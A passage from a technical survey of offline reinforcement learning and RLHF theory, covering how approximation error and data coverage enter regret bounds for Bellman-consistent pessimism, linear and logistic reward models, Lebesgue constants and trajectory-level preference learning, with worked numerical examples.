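In the two-state problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta$ is 0.976, so the bound is 42 times larger than for a complete class. Minimizing $\mathcal{M}$ still gives the correct answer, $w = 0$, while fitted iteration diverges. At $\gamma = 5/6$, $\beta$ is exactly 1. Each round of fitting then leaves $w$ unchanged, and every $w$ minimizes $\mathcal{M}$, so no amount of data identifies the right one.

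Zanette's theorem applies only when the function class contains $Q^\pi$. It removes the part of the approximation error that comes from the Bellman images of other functions, but assumes there is no error of the kind that arises when a reward model cannot represent the true reward. Zanette expects the argument to extend to pessimistic policy learning.

### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the learned policy from the coverage coefficient. Their algorithm collects, for each candidate policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, the value functions that are roughly consistent with the data:

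$$\mathcal{F}_\pi = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}(f,f,\pi) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(g,f,\pi) \le \tau \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(g,f,\pi)$ is the average squared difference between $g(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ in the dataset. This is the corrected objective of Antos and colleagues for the operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value at the start:

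$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

This method is pessimistic only about the predicted value at the start, and the function that predicts this value must roughly satisfy the Bellman equation everywhere in the data. Other pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the value of every poorly covered state and action.

The proof compares $\hat\pi$ with any comparator $\pi$ in three steps. If the threshold $\tau$ is large enough for each $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ to contain a good approximation of $Q^\pi$, then $J(\pi)$ is at most the largest value in $\mathcal{F}_\pi$, and $J(\hat\pi)$ is at least the smallest value in $\mathcal{F}_{\hat\pi}$, each up to an approximation error. By the choice of $\hat\pi$, the smallest value in $\mathcal{F}_{\hat\pi}$ is at least the smallest value in $\mathcal{F}_\pi$. So the regret is at most the gap between the largest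 and smallest values that consistent functions assign to the comparator, plus the approximation error. Functions in $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ have small Bellman errors under $\mu$, and the identity for $f(s_0,\pi) - J(\pi)$ bounds the gap by their Bellman errors under $d^\pi$. Coverage matters only in this last step, and only for the comparator. Xie and colleagues measure it by

$$C = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\|f - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} f\|_{d^{\pi}}^2}{\|f - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} f\|_{\mu}^2},$$

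which is never larger than the largest density ratio and can be much smaller if the functions in the class do not tell the two distributions apart. With unlimited data, the regret against the optimal policy is then of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{real}}^2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The paper writes its two errors as mean squares, and the symbols here stand for their roots. Their definitions use different norms:

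$$\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}^2 = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,\inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \|g - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_\mu^2, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{real}}^2 = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,\sup_{\pi' \in \Pi} \|f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{d^{\pi'}}^2 .$$

The completeness error is an average under the data, but the realizability error contains a supremum over the visits of every policy in $\Pi$. The approximation error therefore includes a requirement that an earlier analysis would have placed on the coverage coefficient. The supremum is needed because the first step of the proof uses a function in the class that predicts $J(\hat\pi)$ well. That function must have a small Bellman error where $\hat\pi$ goes, which is not known in advance. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption follows from two assumptions in earlier work, which measured realizability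 under $\mu$ and assumed that the data cover all policies. An error of $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$ guarantees only $\varepsilon_{\text{real}} \le \sqrt{C_{\text{all}}}\,\varepsilon$.

The example with responses A and B shows how much the choice of norm can matter. Every reward function in that class rates B at least 0.2 above A, although the true rewards are 0.8 for A and 0 for B. With a single step, the Bellman operator returns the true reward, so $\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}$ is the class's error under the data, about 0.10. The supremum in $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ includes the policy "always B", so the best function is a compromise that gives A 0.3 and B 0.5, with an error of 0.5 on each. Pessimism doesn't help, even if the learner observes the rewards themselves, because the least favourable consistent reward also ranks B first. The algorithm therefore picks B and loses 0.8. With a comparator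 coefficient close to 1, the error of 0.5 under both policies is large enough to account for this loss, but the error of 0.10 under the data is not. Single-policy coverage protects against rewards or values that the data leave undetermined, provided that the class contains a function that is accurate under every candidate policy.

The full theorem also treats comparators that the data cover only in part. For any threshold $C_2$, the bound applies the factor $\sqrt{C_2}$ to the comparator's visits that the data cover at that level, and adds a term for the remaining visits that depends on how much the consistent functions disagree there. Suppose a comparator spends 99% of its time where its density ratio is at most 4 and 1% where the ratio is 10,000. Setting $C_2 = 4$ can then reduce the multiplier from 100 to about 2, but it adds 1% of the disagreement, scaled by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the consistent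 functions agree in the uncovered region, the extra term is zero. The algorithm does not use $C_2$, which appears only in the proof. If the comparator is the policy that collected the data, the coefficient is 1, though $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ still refers to all policies.

Searching over every policy is computationally infeasible, so Xie and colleagues also analyse a practical version that alternates pessimistic evaluation with small policy updates. Its guarantees are weaker, and one term grows with $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}^{2/3}$, which turns an error of 0.001 into 0.01 before any multiplier is applied. The coverage coefficient still concerns the comparator's visits, but its Bellman errors are now measured for each policy the algorithm passes through. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for preference-based reinforcement learning from offline data, is built on Bellman-consistent pessimism. There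 the reward is an input to the algorithm, so any error in a reward learned from preferences enters every Bellman target.

### Value gaps and density-ratio classes

Another way to keep the learned policy within the data is to make it imitate the comparator at almost every step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022) does this for problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It gives the learner a second class $\mathcal{W}$ of candidate density ratios. In the ideal case, $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^*$ and $\mathcal{W}$ contains the ratio of the optimal policy's visit distribution to the data distribution. Neither class has to be complete, and the data need to cover only the optimal policy.

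The algorithm discards every value function whose average Bellman error is large under some weighting in $\mathcal{W}$, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted value at the start. It avoids the variance problem because it averages Bellman errors without squaring them. But it can fail when two actions have tied values. In the paper's counterexample, the left action leads to a reward of 1 and the right action to no reward. A wrong value function agrees with $Q^*$ except that it also predicts 1 on the right. The Bellman error tests don't exclude this function, because there are no data on the right-hand branch, and pessimism doesn't exclude it either, because both functions predict 1 at the start. A greedy policy that breaks the tie by going right gets no reward.

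Chen and Jiang therefore admit only functions in which the best action beats the second best by at least $C_{\text{gap}}$ in every state. Pessimism keeps the predicted value at or below the true optimum, up to errors, while each disagreement with the optimal policy would push the prediction up by at least the gap. If $\eta$ bounds the average Bellman error per step, the expected number of disagreements along the optimal policy's path is at most $H\eta/C_{\text{gap}}$. Each disagreement costs at most $H$, so the learned policy loses at most $H^2\eta/C_{\text{gap}}$. With misspecified classes and unlimited data, their theorem gives

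$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{(H^2 + H)\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}} + H^2\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{W}}}{C_{\text{gap}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{W}}$ are the approximation errors of the two classes, the first one computed after the screening for gaps. With ten steps and a gap of 0.1, the factor on $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is 1,100.

No coverage coefficient appears in this expression, again partly because the error is measured in a different norm. $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the largest average Bellman error under any weighting in $\mathcal{W}$, plus an error at the start state. For weights that average 1 and never exceed $C$, Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the first part by $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square Bellman error under the data, so the multiplier reappears when the error is measured in the usual norm. Still, the worst case is taken only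 over $\mathcal{W}$, which the designer chooses and which may be much smaller than the set of all policies.

Increasing $C_{\text{gap}}$ can also increase the approximation error, so it may not shrink the bound. If two actions have equal values in some state, any function that separates them by $C_{\text{gap}}$ has a worst-case error of that order, and the two quantities cancel. Chen and Jiang point out that the bound can remain useful if such states are rare under every weighting in $\mathcal{W}$, because $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is an average.

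### Linear classes under single-policy coverage

For linear value functions, the effect of approximation error can be worse than multiplication by a factor. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study classes of the form $\langle \phi(s,a), w\rangle$ with known features $\phi$ of dimension $d$. Bellman-consistent pessimism requires the class to be nearly closed under $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains all policies that depend only on the current state, and every state has at least two distinct feature vectors, exact closure holds only when the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. Golowich and Moitra assume only a small inherent Bellman error for the greedy operator $\mathcal{T}$, measured in the worst case over states and actions and written here as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}$.

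Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and outputs a policy whose expected regret against any comparator $\pi^*$ is at most

$$C_{\text{lin}} \cdot \text{poly}(d,H) \cdot \Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

$C_{\text{lin}}$ is the feature coverage of the comparator, summed over the steps. When the data cover the whole state space, ordinary value iteration achieves regret proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}$. With the square root, an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 contributes 0.01 instead of 0.0001, before the other factors.

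Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features, two steps, four actions and a coverage coefficient bounded by a constant. In a simplified version of their construction, the second step has two actions. The learner can infer from the data how the second feature contributes to the reward, but not whether the first feature adds to it or subtracts from it. In one state, with an error of 0.01, the actions have features $(1,\, 0.995)$ and $(-1,\, 1.005)$. A comparator that picks at random has average features $(0,1)$, which the data cover perfectly, and earns 1. A learner that maximizes the known part of the reward picks the second action, which looks better by 0.01. If the unknown weight on the first feature is 1, the learner earns 0.005. In another state the small difference is reversed, and the learner can't tell which of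 the two states an action at the first step leads to.

Randomizing between nearly equal actions solves this small problem, and the algorithm does something similar by adding noise to the weights before it chooses an action. But noise increases regret when one action is actually better. The full lower bound includes states with differences of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}$, $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}$ and so on up to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}}$, so no level of noise suits all of them. The best standard deviation for the noise and the resulting regret are both of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE},\infty}}$. The comparator in this construction is not the optimal policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether regret can be linear in the inherent Bellman error when it is.

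## Linear reward models and coverage in feature space

For linear rewards, $r(x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \theta\rangle$, feature coverage can replace density ratios. In practice, the features $\phi$ usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and the weights $\theta$ are fit to the preference comparisons. The theory assumes the features are fixed, but developers often continue to train them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

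### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The standard analysis is by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. It assumes realizability: the true reward is $\langle \phi, \theta^*\rangle$ for some weight vector $\theta^*$ of bounded length. The learner fits $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood to $n$ comparisons. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data and write $\|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

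$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma \;\le\; b_n, \qquad b_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ a universal constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the pairs that annotators compared. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the class allows. It is 0.197 if gaps never exceed 1 and 0.0066 if they can reach 5, so the wider range requires almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

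The weight vectors within $b_n$ of $\hat\theta$ form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions along which the data hardly vary. The algorithm gives each policy its lowest value over this ellipsoid, relative to a reference feature vector $v$:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_\Sigma \le b_n} \langle E_\pi\phi - v,\, \theta\rangle = \langle E_\pi\phi - v,\, \hat\theta\rangle - b_n\,\|E_\pi\phi - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

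It then outputs the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$. As in Bellman-consistent pessimism, the regret is at most the gap between the highest and lowest values that the ellipsoid allows for the comparator, provided that the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,b_n\,\|E_{\pi^*}\phi - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The norm on the right is the comparator's feature coverage $C_{\text{lin}}$ when $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference distribution. The bound doesn't include the learned policy's coverage. To guarantee a regret of $\eta$, the learner needs on the order of $C_{\text{lin}}^2\, d/(\gamma^2\eta^2)$ comparisons, so it needs 100 times as many when $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 10 as when it is 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret proportional to $C_{\text{lin}}\sqrt{d/n}$ for any algorithm. The upper bound doesn't hold for maximizing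 the fitted reward without pessimism. On one problem with four actions, the expected regret of that method is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, while the regret of the pessimistic version falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose there are two responses, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same in both, so the data cannot determine its weight, and with $v = 0$ both responses have infinite coefficients. With $v = (1,0)$, the coefficients are 1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

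### Least squares when no linear reward is exact

The proof fails if $r^*$ is not linear, since there is then no $\theta^*$ for the ellipsoid to contain. To isolate the approximation error, suppose that the learner observes $r^*$ itself on unlimited data and fits it by least squares, and let $\Sigma = E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$. Suppose also that some linear reward $r^\circ = \langle\phi,\theta^\circ\rangle$ lies within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $r^*$ on every prompt and response, and call the residual $h = r^* - r^\circ$. The fitted weights are

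$$\hat\theta = \Sigma^{-1}E_\mu[\phi\, r^*] = \theta^\circ + \Sigma^{-1}E_\mu[\phi\, h].$$

So least squares adds to $r^\circ$ the linear function that is closest to $h$ under the data. This function is a projection of $h$, and a projection is never larger than the original in the norm that defines it. Therefore

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\circ\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \sqrt{E_\mu[h^2]} \;\le\; \varepsilon_\infty.$$

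The error in the fitted value of a policy $\pi$ has two parts, one from the shift in the weights and one from the residual itself. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the first part, and $|h| \le \varepsilon_\infty$ bounds the second:

$$\big|E_\pi[\hat r] - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \big|\langle E_\pi\phi,\, \hat\theta - \theta^\circ\rangle\big| + \big|E_\pi[h]\big| \;\le\; \big(1 + \|E_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big)\,\varepsilon_\infty.$$

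The norm $\|E_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ replaces the $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ in the density-ratio bounds. If the learner observes reward gaps instead of rewards, the same argument applies to feature differences, but the residual can reach $2\varepsilon_\infty$ because both responses contribute to it.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use this argument for a learner who can choose which actions to try. The average of $\|\phi\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ over the data is always $d$, so some response has a coefficient of at least $\sqrt d$. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved that a well-chosen data distribution lowers the largest coefficient to exactly $\sqrt d$. Uniform coverage is therefore a much milder requirement for linear classes than for density ratios, where the coefficient is at least the number of responses. Even with the best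 possible data, though, 4,096 features give a multiplier of 64. For some feature maps, no learner can get far below $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon_\infty$ without examining a number of actions exponential in $d$.

For a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward, the same steps give

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(2 + \|E_{\pi^*}\phi - E_{\hat\pi}\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big)\,\varepsilon_\infty,$$

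which still depends on where the learned policy goes. Pessimism can remove this dependence if the ellipsoid has a radius of at least $\varepsilon_\infty$. It then contains $\theta^\circ$, and with a radius of exactly $\varepsilon_\infty$ the regret is at most $2(1 + \|E_{\pi^*}\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})\,\varepsilon_\infty$. But the radius $b_n$ in the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues accounts only for estimation error and shrinks to zero as data accumulate. With enough comparisons, their pessimistic policy therefore becomes the plain maximizer of a reward that may be wrong. Keeping the radius at $\varepsilon_\infty$ would require knowing $\varepsilon_\infty$, on which the data provide only a lower limit.

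### One feature

Suppose that responses have a single feature and that every comparison in the data compares a response with $\phi = 1$ to a baseline with $\phi = 0$. The baseline has a reward of exactly 0, and some linear reward is within $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$ of the truth everywhere. The learned policy always produces responses with $\phi = 10$. These never occur in the data, so the density ratio is infinite and the bounds based on it are vacuous. But since $\Sigma = 1$, the feature coverage coefficient is 10, and the value error is at most $(1 + 10) \times 0.05 = 0.55$.

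The error can reach this value. Let the best linear reward be $0.5\,\phi$, and let the true reward be 0.55 at $\phi = 1$ and 4.95 at $\phi = 10$, so the linear reward is off by 0.05 at both points. The data cover only $\phi = 1$, so the fitted slope is 0.55 and the prediction at $\phi = 10$ is 5.5, which is 0.55 too high. Maximum likelihood gives the same slope, because annotators prefer the response with $\phi = 1$ in 63.4% of the comparisons, exactly the rate that a slope of 0.55 predicts. A slope of 0.5 would have predicted 62.2%, so an error of only 1.2 percentage points in the preference rate leads to a reward error of 0.55 at $\phi = 10$.

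This calculation needs the worst-case norm. Suppose instead that the true reward equals $\phi$ up to $\phi = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that, as it might if a little detail improves an answer and more adds nothing. A linear reward with slope 1 fits the data perfectly, so the approximation error under the data, $\varepsilon_\mu$, is zero. Multiplying it by the coefficient, which is still 10, also gives zero, but the model predicts 10 at $\phi = 10$, where the true reward is 1. The best linear reward in the worst-case norm has a slope of 2/11 and an error of 9/11, or about 0.82. Multiplying this error by 11 gives 9, which equals the slope-1 model's error at $\phi = 10$.

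Feature coverage transfers a bound from the data to a policy only for functions that are linear in the features. For such a function $g$, $|E_\pi[g]|$ is at most $\|E_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ times the root-mean-square size of $g$ under the data. If $r^\circ$ is the best linear reward under the data, least squares finds it exactly, so the remaining error is $E_\pi[h]$. But $h$ lies outside the span of the features, and neither $\Sigma$ nor the policy's average features constrains its size away from the data. (The regression on reward differences that Lee and colleagues study removes only the part of $h$ that depends on the prompt alone.) Density ratios control $h$ because they apply to any function. An analyst can therefore use either the small error $\varepsilon_\mu$ with a density ratio that may be extremely large, or a moderate feature coefficient with the error $\varepsilon_\infty$, which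 involves responses that nobody has compared.

### What the logistic loss changes

Annotators provide choices instead of numbers, so reward models are usually fitted by logistic regression rather than least squares. When the logistic model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the parameter that brings the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (Hjort, 1990) calls this the "least false" parameter. Its value depends on how the inputs were sampled. Hjort points out that two laboratories that study the same phenomenon but sample differently will estimate different parameters, however much data they collect.

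Let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses and $g^*$ the true reward gap. The least false parameter solves

$$E_\mu\big[z\,\big(\sigma(g^*) - \sigma(\langle z, \hat\theta\rangle)\big)\big] = 0.$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two probabilities equals $w\,(g^* - \langle z,\hat\theta\rangle)$, where $w$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at some point between the true and the fitted gap. So the solution is also a weighted least-squares fit, with weights of at most ¼. Pairs with a large gap get very small weights, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat there.

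The projection argument still works in the weighted norm. If both the true and the fitted gaps stay within the range that defines $\gamma$, every weight is at least $\gamma$, and converting back to the unweighted norm gives

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\circ\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_\infty}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

Least squares on reward gaps would give $2\varepsilon_\infty$ on the right-hand side. The factor $1/\sqrt\gamma$ is 2.3 when gaps stay below 1 and about 12 when they can reach 5. The flat ends of the logistic function therefore amplify approximation error less than estimation error, which grows with $1/\gamma$.

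To see the size of the effect, suppose that some comparisons in the one-feature problem are now between a response with $\phi = 10$ and the baseline, while the true rewards remain 0.55 and 4.95. The table gives the error in the predicted reward at $\phi = 10$ with unlimited data.

| Comparisons with $\phi = 10$ | Density ratio | Feature coefficient | Squared-loss bound | Error, squared loss | Error, logistic loss |
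|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 100 | 7.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

With squared loss, including 1% of such comparisons halves the error, since a response with $\phi = 10$ has a hundred times as much influence on the slope as one with $\phi = 1$. Logistic loss removes most of this advantage, because annotators prefer the response with $\phi = 10$ to the baseline 99.3% of the time, and a model that overestimates that response's reward by 0.43 predicts 99.5%. In the last three rows, the logistic error exceeds the bound for squared loss, so the curvature of the link does increase the error here and is not just a weakness of the proof. Comparing the response with $\phi = 10$ to another of similar quality would be more informative, because the annotators' choices would then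 depend strongly on the reward gap.

### The Lebesgue constant

The bound $\|E_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\varepsilon_\infty$ is not tight in general. The shift in the fitted value is an average of the residual with weights $\langle E_\pi\phi, \Sigma^{-1}\phi\rangle$, so a residual of at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ can shift the value by at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ times the mean absolute weight. Feature coverage, $\|E_\pi\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, is the root-mean-square weight, which is always at least as large as the mean absolute weight. In the 1% row of the table, the mean absolute weight is 5.5 and the feature coverage is 7.1.

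Maran and Szepesvári (2025), in *Beyond Least Squares*, show that the mean absolute weight, maximized over all inputs, is the right measure for uniform error. It equals the Lebesgue constant of the least-squares projection, a quantity from approximation theory. If $\Pi f$ is the least-squares fit to a function $f$ with unlimited data, then

$$\Lambda = \sup_{f}\frac{\|\Pi f\|_\infty}{\|f\|_\infty} = \sup_{x,a}\; E_{(x',a')\sim\mu}\big|\langle\phi(x,a),\, \Sigma^{-1}\phi(x',a')\rangle\big|.$$

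The largest error of the fit is at most $(1 + \Lambda)\,\varepsilon_\infty$. For any feature map and data distribution, there are functions for which this error comes arbitrarily close to $(\Lambda - 1)\,\varepsilon_\infty$ or exceeds it. For example, fitting a straight line to uniform data on the interval from −1 to 1 gives $\Lambda = 5/3$, while the largest feature coefficient is 2.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose the features divide the responses into 100 equally common groups and the model learns one reward for each group. Every response has a feature coefficient of 10, but $\Lambda$ is 1, because the fit only averages within groups and an average never exceeds the largest value. *Beyond Least Squares* reports that, with uniform data on an interval, $\Lambda$ stays bounded for wavelets and grows only logarithmically with the number of Fourier features. It also reports that $\Lambda$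 grows exponentially with the degree for polynomials fitted at equally spaced points. Two reward classes with the same approximation error can therefore have very different worst-case errors after fitting.

$\Lambda$ is a maximum over all inputs, so it describes uniform coverage. For a single policy, the corresponding factor is the mean absolute weight at that policy's average features. A small $\Lambda$ would limit the reward error even for a policy that chooses overestimated responses, but only if $\varepsilon_\infty$ is also small.

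Maran and Szepesvári prove that in ordinary ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, a penalty strong enough to reduce the amplification substantially also causes a constant error on functions the class could have represented exactly. They instead add auxiliary features and penalize only those, choosing the penalties to minimize the Lebesgue constant of the sample. The fit still reproduces every function in the original class.

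*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which amounts to a linear model with infinitely many features and a penalty. The learner chooses the point with the highest fitted value, and its regret includes the term $\Lambda\,\varepsilon_\infty$, with $\Lambda$ computed for the regularized fit. If the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded by 1, $\Lambda$ is bounded by the square root of the effective dimension, the number of features that the penalty leaves active. As the penalty shrinks, this bound can grow polynomially, but for some periodic kernels in one dimension $\Lambda$ itself grows only logarithmically. Common kernels on a bounded domain don't automatically have the required structure. Both papers assume noisy observations of the function itself, so the bound for a reward model trained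 on choices would include the additional factor from the logistic loss.

### Feature coverage on the training prompts

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use feature coverage to answer the different question of how well a policy optimized on $n$ training prompts performs on new ones. The policy generates its own responses during training, so coverage depends on whether the prompts are diverse enough. The key assumption is that the features of every prompt and response lie within a distance of order $1/n$ of the span that the training prompts explore. This condition is uniform because it covers all responses, not just a comparator's.

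Under this assumption, the regret on the KL-regularized objective falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the constant depends on how unevenly the features vary across directions. Running gradient ascent for $T$ steps adds a term of order $T^{-1/4}$ to the regret, and stochastic gradient ascent adds one of order $T^{-1/8}$. Matching the statistical rate would take about $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent or $n^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

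The analysis assumes that the learner has the true rewards during training and that they are linear in the features, so it includes neither estimation error from comparisons nor approximation error. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring misspecification in safety-critical uses could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors. If the training reward were a fitted linear model, the theorem would bound how far the policy falls short of the optimum for that model. The model's errors under the comparator and under the learned policy would add to this bound, with the multipliers derived above.

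## General reward classes learned from comparisons of trajectories

With a linear reward class, a learner can be pessimistic over an ellipsoid of weight vectors. For other classes, such as neural networks, Zhan and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with the set of all rewards that fit the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. The regret bound for their algorithm, FREEHAND, requires the data to cover only the comparator policy, but it assumes that the class contains the true reward. Without that assumption, the estimation error still depends on the comparator's coverage, but part of the approximation error depends on the trajectories the learned policy produces.

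### FREEHAND

FREEHAND assigns a single reward $r(\tau)$ to a whole trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps. This reward doesn't have to be a sum over steps, which suits text, where most quality measures apply to the finished response. From $n$ comparisons between trajectories drawn from $\mu$, the algorithm computes the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ and forms the confidence set

$$\mathcal{R}_n = \big\{ r \in \mathcal{R} : L_n(r) \ge L_n(\hat r) - \zeta \big\},$$

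where $L_n(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices under $r$. The slack $\zeta$ is a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$. Here $N$ is the bracketing number of the class, which is roughly the number of preference models it contains at a resolution of $1/n$. For linear rewards with $d$ features, $\log N$ grows like $d \log n$.

The algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value relative to a known reference distribution $\nu$:

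$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n}\; \big(E_\pi[r] - E_\nu[r]\big).$$

Subtracting the reference value cancels the level of the reward, which comparisons don't determine.

Coverage enters through the class-relative coefficient defined earlier, here written $C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi^*)$. It is the largest ratio, over the rewards in the class, of the error in the gap between comparator and reference to the root-mean-square gap error under the data. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains $r^*$ and all rewards are bounded, Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

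$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \kappa\, C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi^*)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps and $c$ is a universal constant. When the comparator is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference for any sample size. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend the data distribution as $\nu$.

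The proof is short, and it shows exactly where realizability matters. Write $V_r(\pi) = E_\pi[r] - E_\nu[r]$, and let $r_\pi$ be the least favourable reward in $\mathcal{R}_n$ for the policy $\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r_{\pi^*}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[V_{r_{\hat\pi}}(\hat\pi) - V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

If the confidence set contains $r^*$, the least favourable reward for $\hat\pi$ gives it a value no higher than $r^*$ does, so the bracketed term with $\hat\pi$ is at most zero. The remaining term is an error under the comparator $\pi^*$, and $C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi^*)$ converts the error under the data into a bound on it.

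The theorem also assumes known transitions, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. When these are unknown, a second version of the algorithm builds likelihood sets for them too. The error bound then gains a term that depends on how well the data cover the comparator policy's individual steps, and the reward and transition classes must again contain the true reward and transitions.

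### Coverage of whole trajectories

$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi^*)$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ when the data distribution is the reference. Here $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the comparator and its probability under the data. Offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards usually needs only the per-step coefficient $C_{\mathrm{st}}$, the largest such ratio for a state and action at a single step. Suppose a problem has one state and $H$ steps, and the data choose the comparator's action independently with probability $1/C$ at each step. Then $C_{\mathrm{st}} = C$ and $C_{\mathrm{tr}} = C^H$. For $C=2$ and $H=20$, the coefficients are 2 and about a million. Zhan and colleagues state this gap as Proposition 2, and their proof contains a more extreme example, in which $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is at most $C$ and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite.

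Good per-step coverage may not be enough to identify a good policy, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. A two-step version of the example behind Theorem 2 has one state and two actions, left and right. Half of the logged trajectories go left then right, and the other half go right then left. In one problem, each left move earns 1 and each right move earns 0, and in the other these rewards are swapped. Every logged trajectory earns a total of 1 in both problems, so annotators choose at random and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. The best policy repeats the rewarded action and earns 2. Whatever policy the learner picks, its losses in the two problems add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them. Yet $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is only 2, because each action makes up half of the data at each step.

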